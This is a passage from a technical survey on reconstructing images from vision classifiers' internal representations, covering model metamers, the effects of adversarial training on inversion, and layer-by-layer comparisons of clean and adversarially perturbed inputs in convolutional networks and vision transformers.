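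A reconstruction can look realistic even when much of its detail does not come from the features. Perera and colleagues compressed ConvNeXt's features heavily enough to remove much of their detail, although ConvNeXt's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. They then retrained the decoders on the compressed features. The generative decoder's PSNR dropped from 20.8 to 16.8 decibels and its LPIPS doubled, but its images still looked fairly realistic, with an FID of 10.3. A squared-error decoder had an FID of about 157 on the same features. The generative decoder had replaced the missing detail with plausible invented detail. *Looks Too Good To Be True* (2024) derives a general version of this trade-off for image restoration, in which more realistic outputs come with more uncertainty about the original.

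A decoder can also invent details that people would notice. *Generation as Reverse Encoding* (2026) reports that a decoder with 415 million parameters changed the colour of a hat when it worked from the final layer of DINOv2. In DINOv3, which like DINOv2 is not a classifier, decoding a late layer directly gave a PSNR of 19.9 decibels, compared with 30.3 for an early layer. The overall colours of a scene may therefore come from the code while the colour of one small object comes from the decoder, and a single sharp image is not enough to tell which came from which.

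## Whether people recognise the matched images, and what adversarial training changes

When a search uses no image prior, everything in its result comes from the code, the classifier's weights or the starting image, because there is no decoder to fill in missing detail. People can then try to name what the result shows. If they can't, the classifier is insensitive to differences that matter to people.

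### Model metamers

In research on colour vision, metamers are physically different lights that look identical because they cause the same response in the eye. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to artificial networks. Its model metamers are images made from noise that produce nearly the same activations as a natural image at a chosen layer.

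The search starts from a grey image with faint random noise and minimises

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

where A is the code of the natural image and A′ the code of the metamer. It runs for 24,000 steps, and the maximum step size halves every 3,000. It has no smoothness penalty. Feather and colleagues made one adjustment for layers that end in ReLU. The starting noise leaves many of their activations at zero, where ReLU blocks the gradient, so the researchers let the gradient pass through that one ReLU unchanged.

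Each layer of these networks depends only on the layers before it. A metamer that matches at one layer therefore matches at all later layers and gets the same class as the original. Its activations in earlier layers can be quite different.

If a network ignored only what people ignore, people would put every metamer in the same class as its original. A network can pass this test even if the two images look different, because training it only to name objects doesn't require it to distinguish two dogs that people can easily tell apart. Passing proves little by itself, since a network that copied its input would also pass.

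### Recognition at different depths

The researchers took 400 ImageNet validation pictures, 25 from each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, chair and keyboard. Each participant saw each picture once, either in its natural form or as a metamer from one layer of one network. The image appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and the participant then clicked one of 16 icons. Guessing is correct about 6% of the time. People in an earlier laboratory version classified about 89% of natural pictures correctly, and the online participants did at least as well.

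Before showing a metamer to anyone, Feather and colleagues checked that the search had succeeded. The metamer's code had to match the original's more closely, on three measures, than the codes of randomly paired pictures matched each other in a sample of a million pairs. The network also had to put both images in the same one of the 16 categories.

They ran 12 experiments of this kind with 270 participants in all. The main ones gave these results:

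| Networks | Participants | Recognition of metamers from late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Five standard ImageNet classifiers, including AlexNet and ResNet50 | 22 | Near chance |
| Five networks trained on larger datasets | 21 | Near chance |
| Three ResNet50s trained without labels | 21 | Near chance at the final layers |
| ResNet50 and AlexNet trained on stylised pictures | 21 | No better than with standard training |
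| Adversarially trained ResNet50s | 20 | Clearly better, but below natural pictures |
| Adversarially trained AlexNets | 20 | Clearly better, but below natural pictures |

For most networks, people easily recognised the early-layer metamers, which closely resembled the originals. This fits Onoo and colleagues' successful searches at VGG19's early and middle layers. Recognition fell with depth. Many late-layer metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers showed no consistent pattern, so the images apparently contained no clue to the right category.

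Unsuccessful searches can't explain this result. The codes generally matched with correlations close to 1, and the small differences in how well they matched did not predict which metamers people recognised. Other ways of running the search somewhat changed how the metamers looked, but people still couldn't recognise them.

Training a classifier on stylised pictures makes it rely more on shape and less on texture, as people do. Its metamers remained just as hard for people to recognise, so reliance on texture is not the main cause of the difficulty.

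Mahendran and Vedaldi had obtained a recognisable fox from AlexNet's late layers, but their search penalised abrupt changes between pixels. Feather and colleagues added the same kind of penalty to their own search on a standard AlexNet and showed the results to 20 people. Recognition improved but stayed well below that for natural pictures and for metamers from an adversarially trained AlexNet. The penalty also made the codes harder to match. With the strongest penalty, only 2 of 400 metamers from AlexNet's first layer passed the checks.

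### Invariances peculiar to one network

Feather and colleagues tested 28 other networks on the metamers of a standard ResNet50, and the networks mostly failed to recognise those from late layers. If late metamers looked like noise because naming objects requires a network to ignore a great deal, other networks trained for the same task should have recognised them.

Across 219 layers from many networks, the layers whose metamers people recognised well were the same ones whose metamers other networks recognised well. So each network seems to have invariances of its own that the task does not require.

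Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tested this idea by matching several networks at once. Their search takes ten steps to match one network's code, then ten to match the next network's, and keeps rotating for 40,000 steps. They matched layers at 20%, 50% and 80% of each network's depth. At 80%, metamers of the single convolutional network VGG19 were unrecognisable, while those matched to AlexNet, two ResNets and a ConvNeXt together were recognisable. The image has to match all four networks, so a change that only one of them ignores would disrupt the match with the other three.

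The four codes together also contain many more numbers than one code, and these extra constraints may account for part of the improvement, whatever the networks' individual peculiarities. Lukas and colleagues measured recognition with other networks and image metrics instead of people. Given the close agreement that Feather and colleagues found, this is a reasonable substitute when studying convolutional networks, but it is less certain for transformers. Metamers matched to four ordinary transformers looked unnatural and were not recognisable. Those matched to four adversarially trained transformers looked natural but still scored low on recognition.

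People might also have invariances that differ from one person to the next, in which case the metamers would reflect a general property of recognition systems and not a fault of networks. Nobody can check this directly, because generating a person's metamers the way a network's are generated would require access to that person's brain activity. *MAME*, a newer method, uses feedback from human observers to guide the search for metamers. Feather and colleagues argue that such individual invariances are at least avoidable in networks, since changing a network's training or design can greatly reduce them.

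### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training was the most effective training change tested on image networks. It made metamers more recognisable for every variant, although those from late layers were still harder to recognise than natural pictures. The 16 choices also inflate the recognition scores, because a badly distorted image can be enough to tell a boat from a bear.

As a control, the researchers trained networks on random perturbations of the same size, which did not bring the same benefit. Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, give a mathematical reason why random perturbations are so much weaker. Let λ₁, …, λₙ be the code's sensitivities to changes of the input in n perpendicular directions, with λ₁ the largest. For a small perturbation of length ε, the effect on the code is approximately

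adversarial: ε² λ₁ / 2

random, on average: ε² (λ₁ + … + λₙ) / 2n

A 224 by 224 pixel picture has 150,528 input numbers. If a network were very sensitive in one direction and insensitive in all others, a random perturbation would have, on average, 1/150,528 of the effect of an adversarial one. Training on random perturbations would therefore barely reduce that sensitivity.

Greater robustness does not in itself make metamers more recognisable. Across 26 networks, Feather and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between resistance to adversarial examples and recognition of final-layer metamers, but this mostly reflected the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

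Two modified AlexNets resisted adversarial attacks about equally well. One blurred its feature maps slightly before reducing their resolution, and the other began with fixed filters modelled on the brain's primary visual cortex. People recognised the first network's metamers much better, mainly those from intermediate layers. Something about adversarial training besides resistance to attacks must therefore help, but the experiments don't identify it.

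### Inverting the penultimate layer

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, had already found a striking difference between ordinary and adversarially trained networks. They inverted the layer just before the logits in ResNet-50s, again without an image prior, and often started from another photograph instead of noise. Given a starting image x₁ and a target x₂, the search looks for a change δ that minimises

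‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖

where R is the code at that layer.

With the ordinary network, the result usually looked like the starting photograph, although its code was nearly the same as the target's. With the adversarially trained network, the result had the target's main features, though it wasn't an exact match, whichever photograph the search started from. The method also worked for pictures from classes absent from the training data and for structured random patterns, so the network had not simply learned to reproduce the classes it was trained on.

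The ordinary network fails in two ways. It is too sensitive, because a barely visible change to the starting photograph greatly changes its code. It also gives the changed photograph the same code as a completely different one, which researchers call excessive invariance.

Next, Engstrom and colleagues limited how far the image could move from its starting point. With the ordinary network, the search came close to the target code within a short distance. With the adversarially trained network, it needed a limit much larger than the perturbations used in training. Those had a length of at most 3, equivalent to changing every number in a 224 by 224 picture by about two of its 255 brightness levels. Training against tiny perturbations had evidently also changed how the network responded to much larger ones.

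Engstrom and colleagues suggest that an image may have to resemble the target to have a similar code in an adversarially trained network. But Nanda and colleagues found dissimilar images with matching codes in such networks by rewarding distance from the original, so these images exist but are harder to find.

Engstrom and colleagues judged their images by eye, while Nanda and colleagues asked people whether each reconstruction looked more like the original picture or the noise the search started from. The table shows how often people chose the original for ImageNet networks when the search used no regulariser.

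| Network | Ordinary | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.0% | 93.2% |
| ResNet50 | 5.3% | 99.5% |
| VGG16 | 0.0% | 95.5% |

For the adversarially trained networks, LPIPS showed a difference in the same direction as people's judgements but a much smaller one, with only 54% for ResNet50. The network's design also matters. On CIFAR-10's small pictures, the figure from people's judgements was 96% for an adversarially trained ResNet18 but 39% for a VGG16.

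These percentages look much better than the results of Feather and colleagues because the task behind them was easier. A few patches of the right colour are enough to show that an image is closer to a photograph than to noise, whereas naming the object after seeing the image for 300 milliseconds requires a recognisable shape.

On the full ImageNet, Engstrom's ordinary ResNet-50 classified 76% of pictures correctly, while the adversarially trained one classified 58%. A network can therefore be easier to invert but worse at classification.

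### More of the image or an easier search

Teterwak and colleagues point out two possible reasons why searches work better on adversarially trained networks. These networks' codes may contain more of the image, or their gradients may simply lead the search to a more natural result. Both could be true.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that an image has only two properties. The first, s, is the strength of something visible, such as an animal's outline. The second, t, is the strength of a faint pattern that people don't notice. The ordinary network's code is s + 10t. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to the faint pattern, so the adversarially trained network's code is s + 0.1t. The original image has s = 1 and t = 0, so its code is 1 in both networks. The search for a matching image starts from s = 0 and t = 0.

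| | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Search stops at | s = 0.01, t = 0.10 | s = 0.99, t = 0.10 |
| Variation in s that a decoder recovers, if t is always 0 in photographs | 100% | 100% |
| The same, if t varies slightly in photographs | 80% | Over 99.9% |

The ordinary network's gradient points almost entirely towards the faint pattern. The search matches the code by adding that pattern and leaves out the animal. If photographs never contain the pattern, both codes are nevertheless perfect records of the animal, and only the search has failed. If the pattern varies between photographs, it interferes with the ordinary code, and no decoder can fully separate the two. (The last row assumes normal distributions, with standard deviations of 1 for s and 0.05 for t.)

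A decoder trained without gradients from the classifier can therefore help to decide between the explanations. It receives codes the classifier has already computed, so the classifier's gradients don't guide its reconstructions as they would guide a search.

Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021), in *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*, trained decoders of the same design on ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers, using three training goals. The first compares only the pixels of the output and the original, the second also compares their codes, and the third adds a discriminator that rewards realistic images.

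| Classifier | Decoder trained on | PSNR, ordinary | PSNR, adversarially trained | LPIPS, ordinary | LPIPS, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Pixels | 17.6 | 19.9 | 0.624 | 0.596 |
| AlexNet | Pixels and codes | 14.5 | 17.2 | 0.713 | 0.601 |
| AlexNet | Pixels, codes and discriminator | 15.1 | 17.2 | 0.547 | 0.567 |
| VGG-16 | Pixels and codes | 18.4 | 21.1 | 0.327 | 0.225 |
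| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | Pixels and codes | 17.4 | 22.1 | 0.255 | 0.232 |

Only the first row separates the two explanations, because training in all the other rows compares codes. That comparison runs the decoder's output through the classifier and sends gradients back, so easier gradients could have helped. In the first row, adversarial training still raises PSNR by 2.3 decibels, or roughly 40% less squared error. The gain for AlexNet is similar with the other training goals, at 2.7 and 2.2 decibels, so access to the classifier's gradients seems to contribute little to the gain.

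Better gradients therefore can't be the whole explanation, which agrees with the results from Teterwak and colleagues' GAN decoder. But the adversarially trained network's code may be easier to decode without containing more information about the image. The AlexNet decoders had only 4.7 million weights, and a larger decoder might extract more from the ordinary network.

Rojas-Gomez and colleagues also trained four AlexNets against increasingly strong perturbations and inverted them with the full training goal. PSNR rose from 13.1 decibels for an ordinary network to 15.5 at a medium strength, and barely changed at higher strengths. LPIPS was best at the medium strength and got worse beyond it. Similarly, Feather and colleagues found that, among adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones don't reliably have more recognisable metamers.

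Another test enlarged pictures tenfold without retraining the decoders. Enlargement should make reconstruction easier, because it adds no detail and spreads the existing detail over many more activations. PSNR rose to 24.0 decibels for the adversarially trained AlexNet but fell to 13.1 for the ordinary one, so the ordinary network's code probably depends more on patterns of a particular size.

A poor image can also be due to the search alone. Terzi and colleagues inverted an adversarially trained ResNet-50 in two ways using the same target code, once with the network's exact weights and once after a single addition of carefully scaled noise to them. The noise reduced the number of search steps from about 8,000 to about 200 and visibly improved the images.

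A direct comparison of methods supports this. On the adversarially trained AlexNet, Rojas-Gomez and colleagues measured a PSNR of 16.7 decibels for Engstrom's search and 19.9 for the decoder trained on pixels. The same kind of decoder reached 17.6 on the ordinary AlexNet, higher than the search's result on the more favourable, adversarially trained network. PSNR favours the blurry averages that such decoders produce, but the ordinary network's code evidently contains much that a search without a prior would miss.

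### Less information but better pictures

Terzi and colleagues argue that adversarial training reduces the effective information in a code, meaning the information that would survive if small random changes to the weights disturbed the code. An adversarially trained network responds less to any small change in its input, so its code distinguishes fewer inputs once there is noise.

This is consistent with the better reconstructions. In the example with s and t, noise of a given size hides changes in t that are 100 times larger in the adversarially trained network than in the ordinary one. The adversarially trained network's code loses information only about a pattern that people can't see, and it records the animal at least as well as the ordinary network's code does.

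Terzi and colleagues also tested which kinds of information are available in the codes. They kept ImageNet-trained ResNet-50s fixed, apart from a normalisation step, and fitted a new final layer for each of several other tasks. This test, like training a decoder only on pixels, needs no gradients with respect to the image.

| New task | Ordinary | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers in street photographs | 50.5% | 76.9% |
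| CIFAR-10 | 84.7% | 93.8% |
| Bird species | 53.6% | 35.9% |
| Dog breeds | 88.4% | 66.3% |

The adversarially trained network did better on tasks very different from ImageNet, and worse at telling similar birds or dogs apart. It seems to keep more general visual structure and less of the fine detail that separates related ImageNet classes. Its codes hold, in accessible form, more of what makes a reconstruction look right, but not necessarily more of the image overall.

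### Noise and photographs from the same layer

Nanda and colleagues searched for images that matched the original at the layer just before the logits of an ordinary ResNet-50, and almost always ended with images that people found closer to noise than to the original. But when Bordes and colleagues used a diffusion model to generate samples from the same layer, the samples reflected the object's size and the background's colours.

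As in the two-pixel example, the search and the decoder produce different images from the same code. The search usually stops at a pre-image that still looks like noise. The decoder has learned to produce only natural-looking images, and few of those match the code.

Metamers are the relevant test of whether a network is a good model of human vision because they can come from anywhere in the space of possible images, whereas a decoder shows what a layer retains of the photographs that the network normally receives. People may also recognise objects without discarding as much as these networks do. Feather and colleagues suggest that the brain could keep an object's identity and pose as separate variables, so that it can ignore the pose when naming the object without losing it. After adversarial training, a search from noise ends much nearer to the natural images that a decoder produces.

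## Clean and adversarial inputs compared layer by layer

Adversarial examples are the reverse of model metamers. A clean image and its altered copy look the same to people, but the network puts them in different classes. Comparing the network's representations of the two images layer by layer shows how the difference develops, and reconstructing an image from each representation shows whether the original picture can still be recovered.

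A clean image and its adversarial version have different codes at every layer, since two images with the same code at any layer would get the same class. Researchers can measure how large the difference is at each layer and whether it affects the parts of the code that describe the picture.

### Growth with depth

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, followed the difference through Inception-V3. At each layer l they computed

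E_l = ‖Φ_l(x*) − Φ_l(x)‖ / ‖Φ_l(x)‖

where x is the clean image, x* is the altered one, and the bars stand for the sum of absolute values. They averaged the result over 30 adversarial images in which no pixel value had changed by more than 16 of its 255 levels. The difference grew progressively with depth. For images with random noise, it was much smaller at the top layer.

The difference can grow gradually in this way without any single layer failing. If each layer increased the relative difference by 20%, a difference of 3% would become 55% after 16 layers.

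Liao and colleagues noticed the growth when they tried to clean up adversarial images before classifying them. They trained a second network, a denoiser, to restore the original pixels. For the stronger perturbations aimed at Inception-V3, it reduced the average pixel difference from the clean images by 62%, but the classifier's accuracy stayed at about 14%, compared with 77% on clean images. The small remaining difference grew from layer to layer, and at the top layer it was close to the difference produced by the full perturbation.

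They then trained a denoiser to restore the logits instead of the pixels. Its output was further from the clean image than the adversarial image was, yet accuracy rose to 69%. Moving an image closer to the original in pixels is therefore neither enough to bring its late codes much closer nor necessary for them to recover.

### Inverting ordinary adversarial examples

A late code may still contain the original picture even when it differs greatly from the clean image's code. Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019) tested this in *FDA* by using Mahendran and Vedaldi's search to invert the codes of clean images and adversarial examples. They made the adversarial examples with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method that changes the pixels within a fixed limit to change the class scores.

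In VGG-16, the inversions of a clean image and its adversarial copy looked very similar layer by layer, even though the copy was aimed at the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. The inversions also looked very similar for a late feature map in Inception-V3. These are single examples judged by eye, but the researchers also measured distances for 1,000 images at the layer just before the logits. The table gives the average cosine distance between the clean and adversarial codes when no pixel value changes by more than 8 levels.

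| Aim of the perturbation | ResNet-152 | Inception-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Away from the predicted class | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Just past the nearest rival class | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Towards the least likely class | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Disrupting the features of every layer | 0.81 | 0.55 |

The first three rows are ordinary adversarial examples, and their codes are far from those of the clean images. For two vectors of equal length, a cosine distance of 0.49 means a relative squared error of 98%, close to the 100% that would result from replacing the code with zeros. The activations at this layer are never negative, so the largest possible distance is 1. The results would be easier to interpret with a baseline, such as the typical distance between the codes of two unrelated photographs.

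In Inception-V3, inversions of the late feature map were similar for clean and adversarial inputs, but the vector before the logits had moved by 0.41 to 0.51. This vector is the average of the last feature map over its 64 positions, which may help explain the difference. Averaging preserves a small change that is the same at every position but cancels much of the detail that varies between positions, so the perturbation could make up a larger share of the average than of the map.

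Even the logits of adversarial images contain traces of the original class. In a test on ResNet-152 with pixel changes of at most 4 levels, perturbations aimed at the least likely class changed the prediction for 88% of images. The new class had ranked 594th out of 1,000 on average before the change, but the original class fell only to about 90th. When perturbations aimed to move images just across the boundary to the nearest competing class, the new class had ranked about fifth before the change.

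Ganeshan and colleagues also tested whether another network could use the altered features. Show-and-Tell, an image-captioning program, uses a further-trained version of Inception-V3. On a measure of agreement with human captions, it scored 103 for clean images, 47 to 49 for ordinary adversarial examples made for the original Inception-V3, and 3 for white noise. The further training may have weakened the effect of the perturbations. But the program still scored about 32 on ordinary adversarial examples made for its own network, so its features retained some usable information about the picture.

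### Perturbations aimed at the features

Ordinary adversarial examples keep so much of the picture partly because they only have to change the class scores. Ganeshan and colleagues also made perturbations that disrupt the features of every layer, again changing each pixel value by at most 8 levels. The perturbed images still look like the originals to people, but inversions from the late layers of VGG-16 and Inception-V3 no longer showed the original picture.

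The distances alone would not have revealed this, because the disrupted codes in Inception-V3 were 0.55 from the clean ones, hardly more than the 0.51 of one kind of ordinary adversarial example. The direction in which a code moves also matters. Random noise did little harm in Onoo and colleagues' experiment because it mostly pointed in directions that no real picture's code would take. A perturbation aimed at the features can alter the activations that describe the picture while moving the code no further.

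An inversion could still fail because the search has trouble finding a smooth image that matches a very unusual code. The captions make this explanation less likely, since their score fell to 4.9 for images disrupted in this way, close to the score for white noise. A decoder trained on disrupted codes would be a stronger test because it could learn to recover any information that remained.

A perturbation can also make a late layer encode a different image. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) altered a source image so that its code at a chosen layer came close to that of an unrelated guide image. No pixel value changed by more than about 10 levels in most of their tests, and the guide was not visible in any altered natural image.

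They worked mainly with CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, and inverted the altered images with Mahendran and Vedaldi's search. Inversions from the early layers looked more like the source, and those from the later layers looked more like the guide. In almost all cases, the shift from source to guide began at the layer the researchers had chosen to match. When they matched the third convolutional layer, its inversion showed a mixture of the two pictures.

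The distances are consistent with the inversions. With pixel changes limited to 10 levels, matching the guide's code at FC7, the second fully connected layer, reduced the distance between the altered image's code and the guide's to at most 12% of the original distance between source and guide. When the researchers matched the second convolutional layer instead, 66% of the distance remained, and 45% remained even with a limit of 25 levels. Small pixel changes can therefore alter a late code much more than an early one.

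For 100 random pairs matched at FC7, CaffeNet assigned the altered image to the guide's class in 95 cases and never to the source's class. In 71 of another 100 pairs, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours among the codes of other images. By these measures, the altered image's code was far from the source's and typical of natural images like the guide.

Sabour and colleagues also compared these images with ordinary adversarial examples by counting active units, those with activations above zero. The table gives the units active for both the clean source and the altered image as a percentage of those active for at least one.

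| Layer of CaffeNet | Ordinary adversarial example | Image matched to a guide |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 94 | 78 |
| Third convolutional | 85 | 60 |
| Fifth convolutional | 70 | 33 |
| FC7 | 39 | 12 |

Dosovitskiy and Brox found that the pattern of active units contains nearly everything their decoder could recover from AlexNet's fully connected layers. Ordinary adversarial examples keep most of the clean image's pattern in the convolutional layers, but at FC7 well over half of the units active for either the clean or the adversarial image are active for only one of them.

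Such matches exist even in untrained networks. With one kind of random weights, the same limit of 10 levels again left 12% of the distance at FC7, and with another it left 26%. Sabour and colleagues suggest that the structure of deep networks may be a cause. Training also matters. Engstrom and colleagues found that matching the code in a late layer of an adversarially trained network required much larger changes to the image.

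### Adversarial examples decoded from the logits

Teterwak and colleagues used their GAN decoder to see how an adversarial perturbation changes the logits. They made adversarial examples with FGSM, a fast single-step method, and selected images for which it had changed the predictions of both the ordinary and the adversarially trained ResNet-152.

For the adversarially trained network, reconstructions of adversarial images looked about as faithful as those of the clean originals, even though the predicted class had changed. Reconstructions of unperturbed images that the network misclassified were equally faithful. For the ordinary network, some reconstructions changed substantially. A fire engine changed colour and shape and no longer looked like a fire engine.

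The fire engine example is harder to interpret. The ordinary network's logits may have lost the vehicle's appearance, or the decoder may have drawn a typical member of the class that now had the highest score. The decoder was trained only on logits of unaltered photographs, so it may also reconstruct images poorly from adversarial logits. The pictures were chosen because both networks misclassified them, so they don't show how often either network's logits change this much.

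The perturbations were also fairly strong. Pixel values changed by up to 0.1, which is about 25 levels out of 255 if the values run from 0 to 1, and the altered images themselves are visibly noisy.

### Small differences that matter early on

In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) concluded that adversarial attacks mainly disrupt early layers, whereas the results so far might suggest that these layers are almost unaffected and that the disruption starts later. They collected activations after each of the four main blocks of a ResNet-50, at 100 random positions in the clean and adversarial versions of each of 1,000 images. They then compared the clean and adversarial activations using t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together on a two-dimensional map.

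The clean and adversarial collections differed substantially after the first block and hardly overlapped after the fourth. Two other mapping methods gave consistent results. In an adversarially trained network, the two collections matched closely at every block.

Such maps preserve neighbourhoods better than distances, so they show that the two collections are distinguishable but not how far apart they are. A small difference can be easy to detect if it points in a consistent direction. Suppose a layer has 10,000 activations that vary independently between photographs, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A typical code then has a length of 100. If a perturbation changes every activation by 0.05, the change has a length of 5, only 5% of the code's length.

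Suppose a unit in the next layer adds all these activations, with signs that match the perturbation, and divides the total by 100.

| | Effect on the unit's output |
|---|---|
| Typical variation between photographs | 1 |
| The perturbation | 5 |
| Random noise of the same length | about 0.05 |

Measured by distance, the perturbation barely changes the code, but it moves this unit five times as far as the usual variation between photographs does. So a difference that looks negligible in an early layer can be easy to detect and can strongly affect later layers.

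To find out which layers determine resistance to adversarial inputs, Siddiqui and Breuel reset some layers of trained networks and retrained only those. On CIFAR-10's small images, adversarially retraining the early layers of an ordinary network made it much more resistant, while retraining only the late layers did not. Conversely, an adversarially trained network lost its resistance when they retrained its first two groups of layers on clean images, though its accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

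The middle layers of a ResNet-50 also mattered a lot on the full ImageNet, so the paper's conclusion that retraining only the early layers is enough seems too strong for large images. The experiments show where training can make a network resistant, which need not be where the difference between the codes becomes large. An early layer that removes the perturbation protects all the later layers, which would otherwise receive a code that the perturbation has already changed.

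Siddiqui and Breuel found that adversarial images produce features unlike those of any clean image, whereas the images that Sabour and colleagues matched to a guide image had natural-looking codes in late layers. This is probably because Siddiqui and Breuel's perturbations only had to change the class, while those of Sabour and colleagues had to reproduce the code of a real photograph. When Sabour and colleagues tested ordinary adversarial examples, the codes also fitted poorly among the codes of neighbouring natural images.

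### Predictions from intermediate layers

Even if an early layer's activations differ between clean and adversarial images, they may still contain enough information to identify the correct class. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) tested this in *Ensemble everything everywhere* using linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict the class from one layer's activations. They fitted a probe to each layer of a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet and then CIFAR-10, and ran the probes on 128 adversarial images made to fool the full network with pixel changes of at most 8 levels.

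The perturbations lowered the accuracy of the probes only slightly, except in the very last layers. The probability of the intended wrong class also rose only in those layers. An image of a dog altered to be classified as a car therefore still had mostly dog-like activations in the middle of the network.

This fits the similar inversions Ganeshan and colleagues obtained and doesn't conflict with the differences Siddiqui and Breuel found in early layers. A probe depends on particular combinations of activations, and a perturbation can change other combinations that matter more to the next layer. CIFAR-10 also has only ten classes, so a probe can succeed with coarse information.

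The probes did well partly because the perturbations were not aimed at them. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan aimed perturbations at a probe on one layer, its accuracy fell to zero, while probes on distant layers were much less affected. The layers fell into roughly three groups, early, middle and late, and perturbations aimed at one group did not generally transfer to the others. By contrast, Yu, Gao and Xu found in *LAFEAT* (2021) that disturbing the features of an earlier layer often affected the final prediction in several networks built to resist attacks.

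Fort and Lakshminarayanan used their finding to build a defence that combines the predictions of several layers and gives the network each image at several resolutions. They reported that it classified about 72% of adversarial images correctly on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defended networks with the published code and tested them again. Accuracy under the standard test was 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. With perturbations designed for this defence, it fell to 11% and 14%. The standard test scores were high largely because the defence made effective perturbations hard to find.

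The new test doesn't contradict the original observation about the probes, because it used a different network and had a different aim. But it rules out the stronger interpretation that intermediate layers always reliably encode the original class. If they did, combining their predictions should have protected the network much better.

### Vision transformers

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks, but a vision transformer shows a similar pattern. It divides the image into patches and represents each patch as a vector called a token. An extra token, the class token, collects information from the patches, which the network uses to predict the class.

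Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, compared how ViT-B, a 12-layer transformer, represents 500 ImageNet pictures and perturbed copies of them. As in the work of Sabour and colleagues, each perturbation was meant to make the picture's final representation match that of an unrelated target image.

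In layers 0 to 2, the class tokens of the clean and altered pictures were very similar. They moved apart gradually in layers 3 to 8 and sharply in layers 9 to 11, where the altered picture's token also became more like the target's. This late change is unsurprising, since the perturbation was chosen to match the target at the end of the network. The gradual change in the middle layers is more informative, because the perturbation was not chosen to change those layers.

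The patch tokens changed in much the same way. In layers 0 to 2, 80% to 100% of them had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their clean counterparts. Each layer of a transformer calculates an update to every token and adds it to the token's existing value. These running totals stayed more similar between clean and adversarial inputs than the updates did, even in late layers.

Islam and colleagues suggest that these additions preserve some of the original input. However, two running totals can be similar even when the latest updates to them are dissimilar. Suppose two images have the same running total, a vector of length 10, and a layer adds an update of length 2 to each. If the updates are at right angles to each other and to the total, the cosine similarity is 0 between the updates but 100/104, or about 0.96, between the new totals. The next layer receives both the large shared part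 and the small difference.

Some comparisons described as adversarial don't use adversarial examples. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) trained ViT-B/16 on blurred or noisy pictures, which are not chosen to fool a particular network. So the results can't show where an adversarial perturbation takes effect, but they do reveal a limitation of similarity scores.

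Training on strongly blurred pictures raised the accuracy on new blurred pictures from 65% to 75%, and the correct class emerged at an earlier layer. Gao and colleagues also broke down the activations near the end of the network into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once, and compared these features for clean and blurred versions of the same picture. The similarities had nearly the same distribution before and after the training, so networks with similar scores on this measure can still differ in accuracy.

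### The resolution of a reconstruction

Reconstructions have a similar limitation, because an adversarial perturbation is usually smaller than the error of the reconstruction itself. If every pixel value changes by 8 levels out of 255, the mean squared error is 64, so the adversarial image has a PSNR of

10 · log₁₀(255² / 64) ≈ 30 dB

compared with the clean one. This is a lower limit for a perturbation of at most 8 levels, since many values may change by less. The best decoders for the late layers of modern classifiers reach about 21 decibels, which means a typical error of

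255 / 10^(21/20) ≈ 23 levels

Suppose a reconstruction has a PSNR of 21 decibels when compared with the clean image, and its errors are unrelated to the adversarial perturbation. Its mean squared error is then about 516, roughly eight times the perturbation's mean square of 64. Compared with the adversarial image, its error is 516 + 64 = 580, which gives a PSNR of 20.5 decibels. The reconstruction matches the two images almost equally well, and the half-decibel gap is smaller than the difference between many decoders.

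The same calculation for the other experiments gives the following limits, assuming that every pixel value changes by the full amount.

| Study | Largest change, in levels | PSNR of the altered image |
|---|---|---|
| Ganeshan and colleagues, class ranks | 4 | 36 dB |
| Ganeshan and colleagues, distances before the logits | 8 | 30 dB |
| Sabour and colleagues, most tests | 10 | 28 dB |
| Liao and colleagues, growth with depth | 16 | 24 dB |
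| Teterwak and colleagues, if pixel values run from 0 to 1 | 25.5 | 20 dB |

Two codes can therefore differ even when their reconstructions look similar. The search that Ganeshan and colleagues used makes the comparison even less sensitive to small differences, because its smoothness penalty removes the kind of fine patterns that adversarial perturbations often consist of.

Any early layer that preserves its input well will give similar-looking inversions for clean and adversarial images, however strongly the perturbation affects the rest of the network. A more accurate inversion method would not change this, because even a perfect inversion would return the adversarial image, perturbation included, which people can hardly distinguish from the original. Similar inversions are more informative in late layers, where the code could have lost the original picture or, as Sabour and colleagues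 showed, come to represent a different one.

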